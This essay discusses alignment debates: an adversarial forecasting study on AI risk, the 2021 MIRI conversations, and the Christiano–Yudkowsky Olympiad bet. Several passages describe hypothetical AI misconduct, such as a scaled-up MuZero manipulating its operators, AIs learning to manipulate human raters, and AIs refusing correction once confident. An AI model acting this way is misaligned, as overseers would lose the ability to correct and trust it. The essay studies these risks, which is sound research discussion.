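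People could also agree that an event was important but disagree about what it meant. Ten participants said that world economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. A student and mentor could easily spend an hour discussing how likely an event is before noticing that they would draw opposite conclusions from it.

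Poor wording made other questions less useful. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown. But a question about whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate this tendency had no value for the median person in either group. One participant said the answer depended so heavily on who was judging that the forecast was almost meaningless. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary had a similar complaint about the replication question. They asked whether an AI would count if it only restarted copies of itself when someone shut one down, or whether it had to break into secure computing clusters, which is much harder.

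### Understanding the other side

In a final survey, the collaboration measured understanding by asking everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' lists largely matched. Both listed the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real examples behind theoretical arguments as reasons for lower risk, and fast progress and the difficulty of alignment as reasons for higher risk. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was not the main reason for the disagreement.

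A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list. That argument was that humanity survives only if many things go right, some of them unlikely. It reverses the skeptics' leading argument, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Someone who omits the concerned group's first argument can list its other points and still miss why the group starts from such a high estimate of the risk. The researchers did not ask participants whether they felt the other side had understood them, though some volunteered that it had not.

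Karger and colleagues report that tournament participants with strong views about AI risk overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts would be. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, especially when no result is likely to embarrass them. This fits the pattern in the strong proponents' forecasts, which were especially extreme for the distant future but not for the near future. The explanation is worrying for conceptual alignment research, where embarrassing results are rare.

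The collaboration clarified what the groups disagreed about. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the skeptics. They also gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years that included extinction, halving of the population and very low well-being. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Skeptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. A mentor and student in conceptual alignment research may both trust such arguments, in which case neither will raise the skeptics' objection.

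Observers can get part of this understanding with less effort. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an automated method to map arguments about AI risk from the Lex Fridman podcast. It also found that people differed mainly over causes and predictions, not moral values. A student could use a map like this to prepare for a meeting, but would still need to ask which arguments the mentor's view depends on.

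### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall.

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts for three tests of language models, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that occurred, and superforecasters had assigned 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

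In the comments on the collaboration, one reader wrote that if a long argument for high risk fails to move smart people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign that the argument is weak. The superforecasters' poor showing on AI makes their resistance weaker evidence against the argument. It does not show that the concerned group's 20% is right, since someone can predict the speed of progress correctly and still be wrong about whether it ends in catastrophe. Most of the collaboration's own questions resolve in 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute says it will still be unclear then how much success on them should count in favor of a forecast for 2100.

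### When one side is a student

The participants in the collaboration were paid adults, and a skeptic had little reason to fear that a concerned partner would keep them from getting their next job. A student has more reason to give in to a mentor, so agreement is weaker evidence of learning in mentoring than it would have been in the study.

The pair can borrow some of this procedure by each writing down a new forecast next to their original one after the conversation, with the reason for any change. The Institute's researchers would not have discovered that policy news had changed several people's forecasts if they had not collected reasons. If the student's only reason is that the mentor sounded confident, the mentor can ask the student to keep their original forecast until they find a better reason to change it.

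The mentor and student should also each summarize the other's views. The student usually has more reason to study the mentor's views than the reverse, so the mentor's summary is more likely to expose a misunderstanding. The student has to be willing to say when that summary is wrong, and another researcher could moderate if that seems hard.

The results about trusted peers suggest a further precaution. A student might honestly say that their biggest crux is whether the mentor changes position. That may be sensible, since the mentor knows more, but it gives them nothing to investigate together. The mentor can ask for a second crux that does not mention anyone's opinion.

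Some predictions about a student's project also have the advantage of resolving much sooner than a forecast for 2100. The pair can predict whether, by the end of March, the student will have a definition that handles three agreed problem cases. They should choose the cases in advance, because a mentor who decides afterwards whether the definition was good is scoring their own forecast.

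## What the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations show about how the speakers reason

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are chat logs in which researchers from MIRI and other groups debate how hard it will be to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across as many fields as people can. The logs preserve the arguments message by message, whereas the forecasting studies recorded what people believed before and after they argued but published little of the arguing.

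### How MIRI ran the conversations

MIRI hosted the conversations on a private Discord server, and its index lists twelve logs from September to November 2021. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher from outside MIRI, was Eliezer Yudkowsky's main opponent in the first part. Paul Christiano took that role in the second part, on whether AI progress will be gradual or sudden. Ajeya Cotra, Carl Shulman, Jaan Tallinn, Rohin Shah and others joined for some of the logs.

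The first log, on alignment difficulty, covers two typed sessions between Ngo and Yudkowsky, each about four hours long including breaks. Nate Soares moderated, keeping time, pointing out possible cruxes and asking for paraphrases. After each session Ngo summarized both sides in a shared document, and Yudkowsky corrected the summaries in the margin. Soares was not neutral, since he worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI and agreed with him on the main question.

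*2021 MIRI Conversations* names Bensinger as the editor and Matthew Graves as having helped format the logs. They fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, removed some names, and moved some messages to make the conversation easier to follow. MIRI calls the result "deliberately highly unedited and raw", but the speakers knew they would have an audience. Ngo gave this as one reason for avoiding geopolitics, where he felt public claims were more sensitive. Soares offered to cut sensitive passages, but Yudkowsky was reluctant because the rest of the debate would then make less sense.

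The speakers were established researchers, so the series is only an analogy for mentoring. Ngo had much less to fear than a student would in telling Yudkowsky he was wrong. But their conversation does resemble mentoring in that Yudkowsky thought he understood something Ngo did not, and had trouble explaining it. At one point Ngo offered to switch from "skeptical-discussion-mode" to "learning-mode".

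### The argument from pivotal acts

Ngo began by offering as a reason for optimism that AI systems will at some point do most of the work of alignment. Yudkowsky replied that he expected an emergency even if much else went well. For three months to two years, only a few groups would have AGI. After that, so many would have it that somebody would turn up its power and destroy the world. One of the early groups would have to use its AGI to prevent this, and any act powerful enough to do so is called a pivotal act.

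His example was to build tiny self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the kind of chip developers use to train AI. He did not plan to do this, and said he had a safer act in mind that he preferred not to name. He used the example to show how much power such an act would take.

Ngo suggested a milder pivotal act, in which an AI makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Sixteen minutes into the conversation, Ngo answered, "Okay, this seems like a crux on my end." Neither was following the steps of double crux, but Ngo used the word to mark a point that mattered to him.

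Yudkowsky's case depends on what he calls consequentialism, a way of solving problems in which a system searches through possible actions and selects those that lead to a high-scoring result. This differs from the term's meaning in ethics, where it is the view that an act's consequences determine whether it is right. A cat is a simple case, because it ends up with the mouse from many different starting positions. The system doesn't need feelings or ambition. Yudkowsky suggested imagining a broken time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips.

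He argued that any sufficient pivotal act requires a powerful search of this kind. If simple actions could save the world, people could take them now. A plan that succeeds where people can't must cope with many obstacles, and finding such a plan means searching widely through possible futures. A system that can do this for one goal can do it for others, including goals that people would get in the way of. He compared this to training an AI to drive red cars, which also gives it nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones. He told Ngo that the danger therefore comes from "the work you're trying to do", however the machine does it.

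Yudkowsky did not claim that a safe exception was impossible, but he thought ordinary training would find the general ability first, and nobody would have time to work out how to avoid this before someone else destroyed the world.

### Ngo's reply

Ngo thought that developers might build systems that understand the world much better than people do but are "significantly less agentic", meaning that they would have weaker large-scale motives and less ability to pursue them over long periods. He saw GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as some evidence for this, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic.

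He also argued that people are a poor guide to AI. Human brains evolved in bodies that had to survive and compete, and evolution had barely optimized them for science. Developers could train an AI on mathematics or experimental data without those pressures. Ngo imagined a system that is excellent at experiments lasting a few hours or days but forgets what it is doing after a week, because nobody trained it to have a long-term memory. Yudkowsky replied that one existing model, trained on passages of about 380 tokens (small chunks of text), also worked on passages of about 4,000. The tenfold increase did not surprise Ngo, but a hundredfold increase would have surprised him a little.

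Yudkowsky and Ngo each accused the other's side of a predictable bias. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how easily they can be separated. Ngo answered that people who don't know how abilities work will also tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would expect every sentient creature to both see and hear. Both biases are plausible, so pointing them out could not settle how easily abilities can be separated.

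The speakers made more progress when they considered an easier task. Yudkowsky said that if a machine-checkable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would immediately make theorem-proving AI the main line of research. A system might write such a proof with many shallow patterns, without reasoning as generally as people do. This reduced the disagreement a good deal. Yudkowsky accepted that a narrow system might greatly outperform people, but he did not think anything so narrow could prevent the disaster.

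Ngo then wanted to know why alignment research was so different from proving theorems, and Yudkowsky asked him to predict the answer. Ngo correctly guessed that people have to understand and judge the results, and that science requires knowledge of the real world. Yudkowsky added that a scientist also has to design experiments, which requires planning. Asking for a prediction is useful for mentors because a student can accept an explanation without being able to produce it.

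In the second session, Ngo tried another way to separate understanding from agency. He described a planner that receives an imaginary situation and a goal, and writes a plan without wanting anything in the real world. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a system might be somewhat safer. But he said it was "one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous system he had been describing, because someone could give it the real world as its imaginary situation.

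Ngo asked whether training could produce a system that spent 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1% would be lethal in a system that could design nanotechnology. Ngo said he was thinking about systems only somewhat beyond human ability. They disagreed partly because they had different levels of capability in mind, and Yudkowsky did not think the lower level was enough for a pivotal act.

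### Soares's laser and the point where they stopped

Soares suspected that part of Yudkowsky's argument had not come across, so he wrote his own explanation. He compared a plan that works to a laser beam, in which all the light acts together. By contrast, a plan to trade five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges wastes an orange. A good plan avoids such mistakes and corrects its course, much as someone might refocus the beam in fog and redirect it around mirrors.

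The analogy is mainly about corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down. Shutting down an AI is like scattering the beam, and changing its goal is like putting a mirror in the way. Developers want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except these two interventions. Soares called such a plan "a very unnatural sort of object".

Yudkowsky replied "GOOD ANALOGY", and added, "But then, I already know why that's true". His approval confirms that the analogy matches his view, but is weak evidence that anyone else would learn from it. Soares therefore asked Ngo for a paraphrase, saying he wanted to check that Ngo had understood the argument, whether or not he accepted it. Soares guessed that Ngo did understand it but hoped to save the world without lasers, using systems closer to the language models of the time. Soares doubted that such systems would be powerful enough,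 though he admitted that GPT-3 had surprised him.

By then, neither speaker could change the other's mind in the live argument. Near the end of the second session, Ngo said that Yudkowsky deferred "too much to one very high-level abstraction". He thought Yudkowsky had made the same mistake years earlier, when arguing with the economist Robin Hanson about self-improving AI. Yudkowsky replied that this was "what it could potentially feel like from the inside to not get an abstraction".

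Either of them could have been right, but Yudkowsky's reply makes Ngo's criticism hard to use. If doubting the abstraction is a sign of not having understood it, a listener's continued doubt can't count as evidence against it. Ngo also couldn't examine an idea he didn't yet have.

Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the question in public comments, which Bensinger quoted at the start of *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the last log in the series. Ngo asked for impressive predictions that Yudkowsky's theory of consequentialism had made in advance, and said that without them he could not tell it from vague theories such as the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test. He argued that nobody asks what calculus has discovered before using it to describe the planets, and that the right question is whether the planets behave as the calculation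 assumes.

Yudkowsky is right about calculus, but anyone can learn calculus and check how it applies. Ngo pointed out that the abstraction was in Yudkowsky's head and not in his own. Most students are in Ngo's position, where advance predictions are one of the few tests available.

### One detailed future or many possible ones

Yudkowsky calls the future he expects his "mainline", and he was willing to describe it in detail. His opponents usually argued from a spread of possibilities. Ngo said early on that he was "fairly uncertain over a broad range of possibilities" for how hard alignment would be. Later in the first session, he warned that if they kept discussing pivotal acts, he would often have to say he couldn't rule something out.

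Yudkowsky replied that people with vague enough views can always find a way things might go well, even in a doomed world. He thought it better to ask where "your knowledge, rather than your ignorance" gives a reason to expect success. Ngo called this a fair point, but said that the idea of a pivotal act also assumes doom by default. They agreed to keep Yudkowsky's framing to stick to one line of discussion, and left the dispute about method unresolved.

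Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, asked Yudkowsky for a story in which an AI company builds a superintelligence and everyone dies. Yudkowsky started from MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns how a game works and plans its moves. He imagined a much larger version that plays every video game, predicts text and images, and does simple tasks with robots. As its planning improves, it works out that people affect its results and starts manipulating those people. The company notices this warning sign but can't fix the cause, while AGI becomes easier for everyone else to build.

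Shah questioned the story as it went along. He doubted that manipulation would appear so quickly, but was willing to assume it. He agreed that the company would be in trouble if alignment was as hard as Yudkowsky believed. Within half an hour they had ruled out several steps as the main source of their disagreement. They could not have done this if Yudkowsky had only said that advanced AI was dangerous.

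Shah objected that the simple concrete stories about the future were wrong and the complicated ones were implausible, whether they ended well or badly. The most confusing part of Yudkowsky's view, for him, was "how confident it is". He usually agreed that people would have to solve a given problem to guarantee safety, but not that they would almost certainly die if they didn't.

Yudkowsky compared AI to a rocket, which tends to explode unless engineers control every part of the design. He said that when people describe what they expect to happen, they usually describe everything going to plan, whereas a realistic forecaster would be pessimistic enough that good surprises were as common as bad ones. Soares pointed out that Shah might simply doubt that alignment was like rocketry, since many things do work out easily.

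A detailed story gives a critic something to question, but each added detail makes the whole story less likely. A hypothetical story with six steps, each 90% likely if the earlier ones have happened, has a 53% chance of coming true. Yudkowsky also based his confidence on several separate problems that he considered fundamental, and told Ngo that removing five causes of failure helps little if two harder ones remain. The MuZero story doesn't show how likely each problem is to be fatal, which a listener would need to know to assess his confidence.

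Shah suggested that his real crux with Yudkowsky might be the claim that people must align a superintelligence on the first try. He agreed that a failure with a system nobody can control would be fatal, but not that work on weaker systems would reveal almost nothing about that situation. Yudkowsky said that early failures do teach something, citing the researchers who in 1955 hoped to make great progress on AI in one summer. They learned that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to solve it.

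### Whether details destroy hope

Yudkowsky also thought other people were more hopeful because they combined desirable features without asking what kind of machine could have them all. He compared them to alchemists who hoped to find one metal with the shine of gold, the hardness of steel and the ability of flesh to heal itself. He said that "any consistent reasonable story about underlying mechanisms will give you less optimistic forecasts" than combining features freely.

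This claim came up while Shah and Yudkowsky were discussing a training method called debate. Shah described a crude version that people could already program. A person asks a question, two copies of an AI answer it and argue, and a judge rewards the better one. The questions start with easy topics, such as mathematical proofs, and eventually turn to how to carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky said this was more concrete than anything he had managed to get from Christiano on the subject.

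He then asked what would happen inside such a system if it learned to write good scientific text. A human scientist forms a hypothesis, notices where it fails and changes it to predict better. Yudkowsky thought an AI would have to do similar goal-directed work, or do the same job in some way nobody had described. Shah accepted that the AI would probably work like the scientist, but he did not see why its goals would have to be bad, since people do science without making prediction their ultimate aim.

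Shah responded to the general claim about mechanisms by saying, "I do not in fact understand why that is true". He added that he was arguing from what the training process selects for, not combining features freely, and thought that he and Yudkowsky might disagree about whether such arguments are more trustworthy than arguments about internal mechanisms. He also objected that when he asked why an AI would have a bad goal, Yudkowsky often explained how dangerous the AI would be if it had one. That explanation assumes the goal is bad, so using it to show that the goal would be bad is circular.

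Part of Yudkowsky's claim is nearly a truism. People who can combine any features they like can imagine an outcome at least as good as the best one a real machine allows. It doesn't follow that every realistic story ends badly. An engineer who learns that no metal has all three of the alchemists' properties may still be able to make a good sword.

Yudkowsky later returned to Shah's question and gave two kinds of reason to expect bad goals. First, training may produce goals that fit the developers' aim only in the situations it covers, while the AI's abilities keep working in new ones. He compared this to how natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, but people later built Moon rockets without much regard for that aim. Second, human ratings contain systematic errors, and an AI that learned exactly what produces high ratings would learn that manipulating the raters also works.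 These reasons answer Shah's question much more directly than the claim about stories did. Shah had already listed similar arguments as ones he understood but did not necessarily accept, so the two were now disagreeing about how strong the arguments were.

### What an essay would have hidden

An essay by either side would probably have presented these arguments more cleanly but left out the work of reaching them, much of which consisted of failed paraphrases. In his first summary, Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky thought alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this was "literally declaring for lying down and dying". He meant that people were not on course to succeed, which did not rule out their changing course. After two rounds of corrections, Ngo added "on our current trajectory" and Yudkowsky accepted the sentence.

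Ngo and Shah also each described a point as Yudkowsky's core idea or main argument, and he objected each time. He said he chose his arguments to fit whatever the other person found hard to accept. Shah then asked whether refuting the argument would make a big difference to Yudkowsky's overall view, in effect whether it was a crux. Yudkowsky gave no direct answer in the log. A student who hears only the reasons a mentor has tailored to them may not learn which ones support the mentor's own view.

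Ngo did most of the paraphrasing in his conversation with Yudkowsky. When Ngo asked him to summarize Ngo's position, Yudkowsky answered, "I'm not sure I could summarize your position in a non-straw way." At the end of the second session, Soares asked that Yudkowsky paraphrase Ngo's complaint about abstractions until Ngo was satisfied, and they left this for the next discussion. Soares was right to ask, because Yudkowsky needed to be able to state the objection before he could answer it convincingly.

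The speakers also repeatedly asked for concrete cases. When Shah brought up debate, Yudkowsky wrote, "further concreteness, please!" Yudkowsky had earlier asked what it would mean for a safe, narrow AI to help with alignment. Shah suggested that it could label the parts of a neural network, rewrite the network as readable code or search for inputs that cause bad behavior. Yudkowsky pointed out that this was far from both a superhuman AI that solves alignment and an AI that helps with literature reviews. Shah agreed that separating these meanings was useful, but noticed that their disagreement did not depend on the distinction.

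Yudkowsky could not always give details. When Shah asked which misaligned goal the enlarged MuZero would pursue, Yudkowsky said it was very hard to guess and offered to make up "weird false specifics". Shah accepted that some dangers might be real even though nobody could describe them in advance. Tallinn, who was reading along, said the MuZero discussion had felt like more tangible progress than the abstract discussion.

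Sometimes a speaker answered a position the other did not hold. Yudkowsky began the first session by saying optimists usually have a particular method in mind and have missed a difficulty in it. Ngo replied that he was not confident in any particular method. When Yudkowsky reread the log two months later, he saw that he had arrived with guesses about the sticking point and had sometimes addressed those before answering Ngo's questions. He admitted that "this looks evasive or like point-missing".

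Shah and Yudkowsky had a longer misunderstanding about corrigibility. Shah defended a design in which an AI is uncertain about what people want and learns it by observing them. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would stop accepting corrections once it thought it knew enough. After about half an hour, Shah explained that he was using "corrigibility" to mean a way of learning what people want. Yudkowsky replied, "that is absolutely not how I intended the word to be used". He meant a property that keeps people alive if they have built the AI wrongly. Shah's former colleagues had separate names for the two ideas, but it was late at night and he forgot to keep them apart.

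A question about a specific case cleared up another misunderstanding. Shah had taken Yudkowsky to mean that a powerful plan is dangerous no matter who writes it. He asked whether an intelligent person could write a plan to help aliens while still accepting correction from the aliens. Yudkowsky and Soares said such a person could but would not want to. Shah then understood that the danger also depended on the planner's motives, and that reading a plan gives little protection if a hostile planner wrote it to look convincing.

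Lastly, Yudkowsky appealed to experience that he could not put into writing. He told Ngo that people need practice to recognize consequentialism in many places, but that he had "not figured out the homework exercises". Human intelligence and evolution had not been enough for him to understand the general idea, and he understood it only after working through a third example in an unpublished story about time travel. His belief that corrigibility is unnatural came partly from workshops where people spent days proposing designs and watching each one fail. He worried that understanding his point to Shah about mechanisms might require "a kind of life experience that's very hard to obtain".

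These could be honest reports of tacit judgment, but a mistaken person might say much the same. Ngo responded well to the uncertainty by asking how Yudkowsky had come to his belief and what the closest human example was. They then discussed which parts of a cat's brain help it catch a mouse, and Ngo could disagree about the cat without first accepting the whole theory. By the end of the second session, Ngo said he had a much better outline of Yudkowsky's views on consequentialism, though not the details.

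## What participants and readers took from the published dialogues

MIRI finished posting the logs in early 2022, and *AI views and disagreements AMA* then invited the public to question Christiano, Ngo, Shah, Soares and Yudkowsky on March 2. Their answers, some later reviews and the result of a bet give some idea of what the debates achieved.

### What the speakers concluded

Ngo had spent much of the debate questioning Yudkowsky's views, so after the first sessions he wrote down some of his own. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* presents this document with margin comments from Yudkowsky, Shulman and others. The clearest changes of mind in it are about politics. Ngo had guessed that the United States and China could stop other countries from leading in AI with about as much effort as a ban on chemical weapons takes. Yudkowsky called this wholly false, because few people profit from chemical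 weapons and many profit from AI. Shulman agreed that an AI ban would be much harder, but pointed out that the most advanced chips all come from a single supply chain, which depends on one Dutch maker of lithography machines. Yudkowsky wrote that he had "updated somewhat" on hearing this. Near the end, Ngo decided that the measures he was counting on needed too much competent effort to justify his optimism.

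In that exchange, Shulman could change an estimate by supplying a fact about the chip industry. Nobody had a comparable fact about whether understanding can be separated from pursuing goals, and neither side changed its view much on that question.

Yudkowsky also kept some of his reasons to himself. Ngo had suggested that Yudkowsky lacked a detailed account of what makes people so much more capable than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky answered that he doesn't sound confident without a detailed picture, but that winning the debate by listing the abilities that systems like GPT-3 still needed would not benefit the world. Ngo called this a big sticking point and asked how they could get past it without releasing dangerous information. MIRI's publication of the debate gave Yudkowsky a reason to leave out part of his case.

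In the question session, a reader quoted Ngo's verdict on the exchange. Ngo did not find Yudkowsky's intuitions about intelligence too implausible, but he did not think they could support conclusions as strong as Yudkowsky's. He expected further debate to run into the same disagreement about high-level abstractions. He thought it would be more productive to try to inhabit Yudkowsky's view "deeply enough to rederive his conclusions", and then look for new explanations that would lead to clearer cruxes.

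This differs from deference because the person has to produce the reasons themselves. A student could try it on a small scale by writing down what the mentor will think of a new proposal, and why, before asking. Someone who practices a view for months may start to find it natural without having tested it. Ngo's last step, coming back with sharper points of disagreement, gives some protection against this.

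Shah said conversations go differently with people who have taken on a view secondhand. His plan is for researchers to find a cheap way to align AI and for everyone to adopt it. He expects Yudkowsky to say that this would count as a pivotal act but that nobody will find such a method in time, so the two of them discuss whether that is true. When Shah presents the same plan to people who defer to Yudkowsky, they start thinking about pivotal acts instead.

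Another question was why Yudkowsky's opponents so often seemed to say things that were merely "not absurd" and did not come from a complete picture of the future. Christiano replied that his picture was complete but consisted of probabilities over many possible worlds. He compared his thinking to drawing random samples and starting again when he noticed an inconsistency. He suspected that Yudkowsky was overselling his own way of thinking about the future, but he attributed more of the difference to communication style, which he traced partly to different skills, tastes and standards for how people should argue.

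Shah gave a very similar answer before he had seen Christiano's. He explained that when he says "maybe X happens", he means that he gives X some probability. Two independent answers are stronger evidence than one, but both men were describing their own thinking, which nobody else could check.

After the debates, readers were still asking the optimists for the kind of story that Yudkowsky had told about MuZero. One commenter who shared Yudkowsky's outlook argued that people who keep track of separate features of the future can forget which ones are incompatible, much as someone might claim to be imagining a number that is both even and odd. To avoid this, the commenter asked for one complete example of a hopeful future, described in full detail. Another reader made the same request to Ngo, Christiano and Shah. Shah offered a rough document he had written a couple of years earlier, but warned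 that it hardly touched on how intelligence works, which he saw as the main source of the disagreement.

After the debates, Filan interviewed Ngo on his podcast in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. Ngo said that general intelligence is still a loose concept, and hoped that researchers would make it precise, as physicists did with energy after the industrial revolution had begun. He had criticized Yudkowsky for relying on an abstraction that nobody could state clearly, and here he relied on a vague one himself. But he needed only the rough idea that some machines are more intelligent than others, whereas Yudkowsky used his abstraction to predict what such machines would do.

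Experienced researchers also defer to others. When Filan asked when AGI would arrive, Ngo said that he largely deferred to a report by Ajeya Cotra, which he remembered as giving a median date of around 2045 or 2050. Because Ngo named the report, a listener who distrusted it could discount his answer, which a student can't do after hearing only "probably around 2050" from a mentor.

### What readers made of the series

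One reader of the series was glad to see people discuss in public what they would normally discuss in private. But the logs came to 198,846 words, about 13 hours of reading at 250 words a minute, and the reader asked whether anyone would invest in summarizing them. Bensinger, who edited the series, replied that he would prefer deep partial summaries to a shallow complete one, and that he wanted people to say what had changed their own minds. That is good advice for a student, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to read the logs.

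The most detailed complaints come from one reader's notes on the MIRI conversations, posted on a site called Issawiki. The reader found the second log between Ngo and Yudkowsky "frustrating to read", because the two spent so long on how people ought to reason that they neglected the question itself. The reader also found it hard to tell why Ngo was asking particular questions, because he seldom gave his own opinion. The reader thought Soares had moderated well but wished he had done more to choose topics and hold the speakers to them. The cruxes the reader took away were ones Soares had raised, such as whether AI too weak to be frightening could still end the period of danger.

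Ngo's document disappointed the same reader, who had expected a clear case for optimism and finished it thinking, "What even is the case here?" After rereading it several times, the reader pieced together a five-part argument but still wasn't sure of having understood it. This may be partly due to the format. Ngo built much of the document around his disagreements with Yudkowsky, so it reads more like a set of replies than a standalone case for optimism.

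A review written more than a year after the series appeared was much more favorable. The reviewer thought one of the logs might be the best in the series and found many of Yudkowsky's and Soares's points both important and obvious. The reviewer regretted spending two years supporting a network of people and organizations whose plans assumed that those arguments were false. The field had trouble taking the arguments seriously, the reviewer wrote, because many people's jobs and funding depended on that assumption. Closer engagement with the dialogues might have prevented what the reviewer considered one of the biggest mistakes of their life.

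Someone defended the reviewer by saying that the log had not existed two years earlier. The reviewer replied that they had helped edit an early version a few months before it came out. They had therefore read the arguments closely near the start of those two years, and that had not been enough. The reviewer thought it would have helped to have dialogues, for example between Yudkowsky and Soares, that began by accepting the pessimistic arguments and asked what to do next.

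The logs made a strong impression on one experienced reader, though the review does not establish that the impression was correct. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky had been quite wrong, because GPT models showed that a system could be fairly intelligent without being an agent. The same reader feared that economic pressure would lead people to build agents anyway, as companies have since done.

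People who gained nothing from the dialogues seldom write reviews, since someone who gave up two hours into the first log has little reason to say so a year later. The most favorable opinions here also come from people who had worked on the series. The Issawiki notes are therefore especially useful, though they are only one person's opinion. A survey of everyone who opened the first log, including those who stopped reading, would give a fairer picture.

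### The wager on the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a forecast on which they clearly differed, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which school students attempt six hard problems. Christiano (2022) reports in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

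The stake was credibility. Christiano proposed a standard way of scoring it, in which each forecaster earns credit according to how much more probability they gave to what actually happened:

Credit to Yudkowsky if an AI wins gold = log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

Credit to Christiano if none does = log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

One bit means that an observer who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano at first recommended this, but moved the recommendation to a footnote after a commenter objected that neither of them had studied the question for long. The commenter would have increased Yudkowsky's weight by only about 5%.

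Yudkowsky won his wager with Christiano over whether an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in 2025, just enough for gold. A prediction market on the wager, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, was set to pay out if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A commenter later reported that the market had paid out, with Christiano's confirmation.

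The result was also a surprise by Yudkowsky's forecast, since he had put the chance of an AI winning gold below 50%. One commenter on Christiano's post had put it at 30%, and under the same scoring rule beat Yudkowsky by nearly as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano.

Luck also played a part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. It found only one other year since 2000 with at least five problems as easy as the five the models solved. Those five were no harder than problems that AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was so hard that no system found even the right final answer. Christiano had separately forecast a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the four contests, and in 2025 none did.

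Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI progress suddenly becomes extremely fast, from 30% to 50%. But he warned that the wager was mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in theorem proving, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. The result would therefore be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in areas where many companies compete, which was much closer to his disagreement with Yudkowsky.

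He added another reason in a comment on the prediction market, before the 2025 contest. He had first guessed that gold was well over five years away, but raised his odds within a week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. He had seen no new AI results by then, so he concluded that his error was "not really about AI forecasting". He thought people tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field, and that Yudkowsky had picked the one of his claims that seemed most wrong. He conceded that AI had improved at mathematics much faster than he expected, near the 90th percentile of his forecast.

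That concession seems the right lesson to draw. Christiano underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, and Yudkowsky deserves some credit for underestimating it less. The wager is much weaker evidence about whether progress comes in jumps. Epoch AI regards the medal as a small step, because one of Google's models had already solved a harder problem from a similar American contest, and publicly available models came fairly close to solving some of the Olympiad problems. If anything, this looks like the gradual progress Christiano predicted, but sooner than he expected.

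The two men struggled to find anything better to bet on. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, including a doubling of the world economy within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but noticed that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended first. One reader of the final terms had lost track of which theories had produced the disagreement.

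A mentor and student who bet on a project will have the same problem, since the events that resolve quickly are often only loosely related to the main dispute. They can copy Christiano by writing down beforehand how much each result would change their view of the larger question. They also need many bets, because it would take five wins like Yudkowsky's to move an observer from equal trust in both sides to odds of about 30 to 1 in the winner's favor.

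### Making dialogues easier to start

Conjecture, an AI safety company, held discussions between alignment researchers in 2022. A year later, LessWrong opened its dialogue feature to all users after only about ten dialogues. One example in *Announcing Dialogues* is Kwa's conversation about his year at MIRI. Another is an interview with Joseph Bloom about why he chose alignment over biology and what many aspiring researchers get wrong.

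Interviews suit a junior researcher because the senior person has little to prepare. Several people who replied to the announcement offered to ask the questions, and one wanted to help others share ideas they didn't want to turn into a whole post. Another user complained that dialogues earned too little recognition for the effort they took, but someone who had published a few said each had taken much less time than almost any of their ordinary posts.

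Finding a partner was harder. *New LessWrong feature* introduced a matching page, which listed the users whose writing a person had upvoted most over the previous 18 months. The person ticked anyone they wanted to talk to, and the site revealed the tick only if the other user had ticked them too. It then asked both for topics and opened a draft. The site's developers believed that many important conversations failed to happen only because nobody had arranged them.

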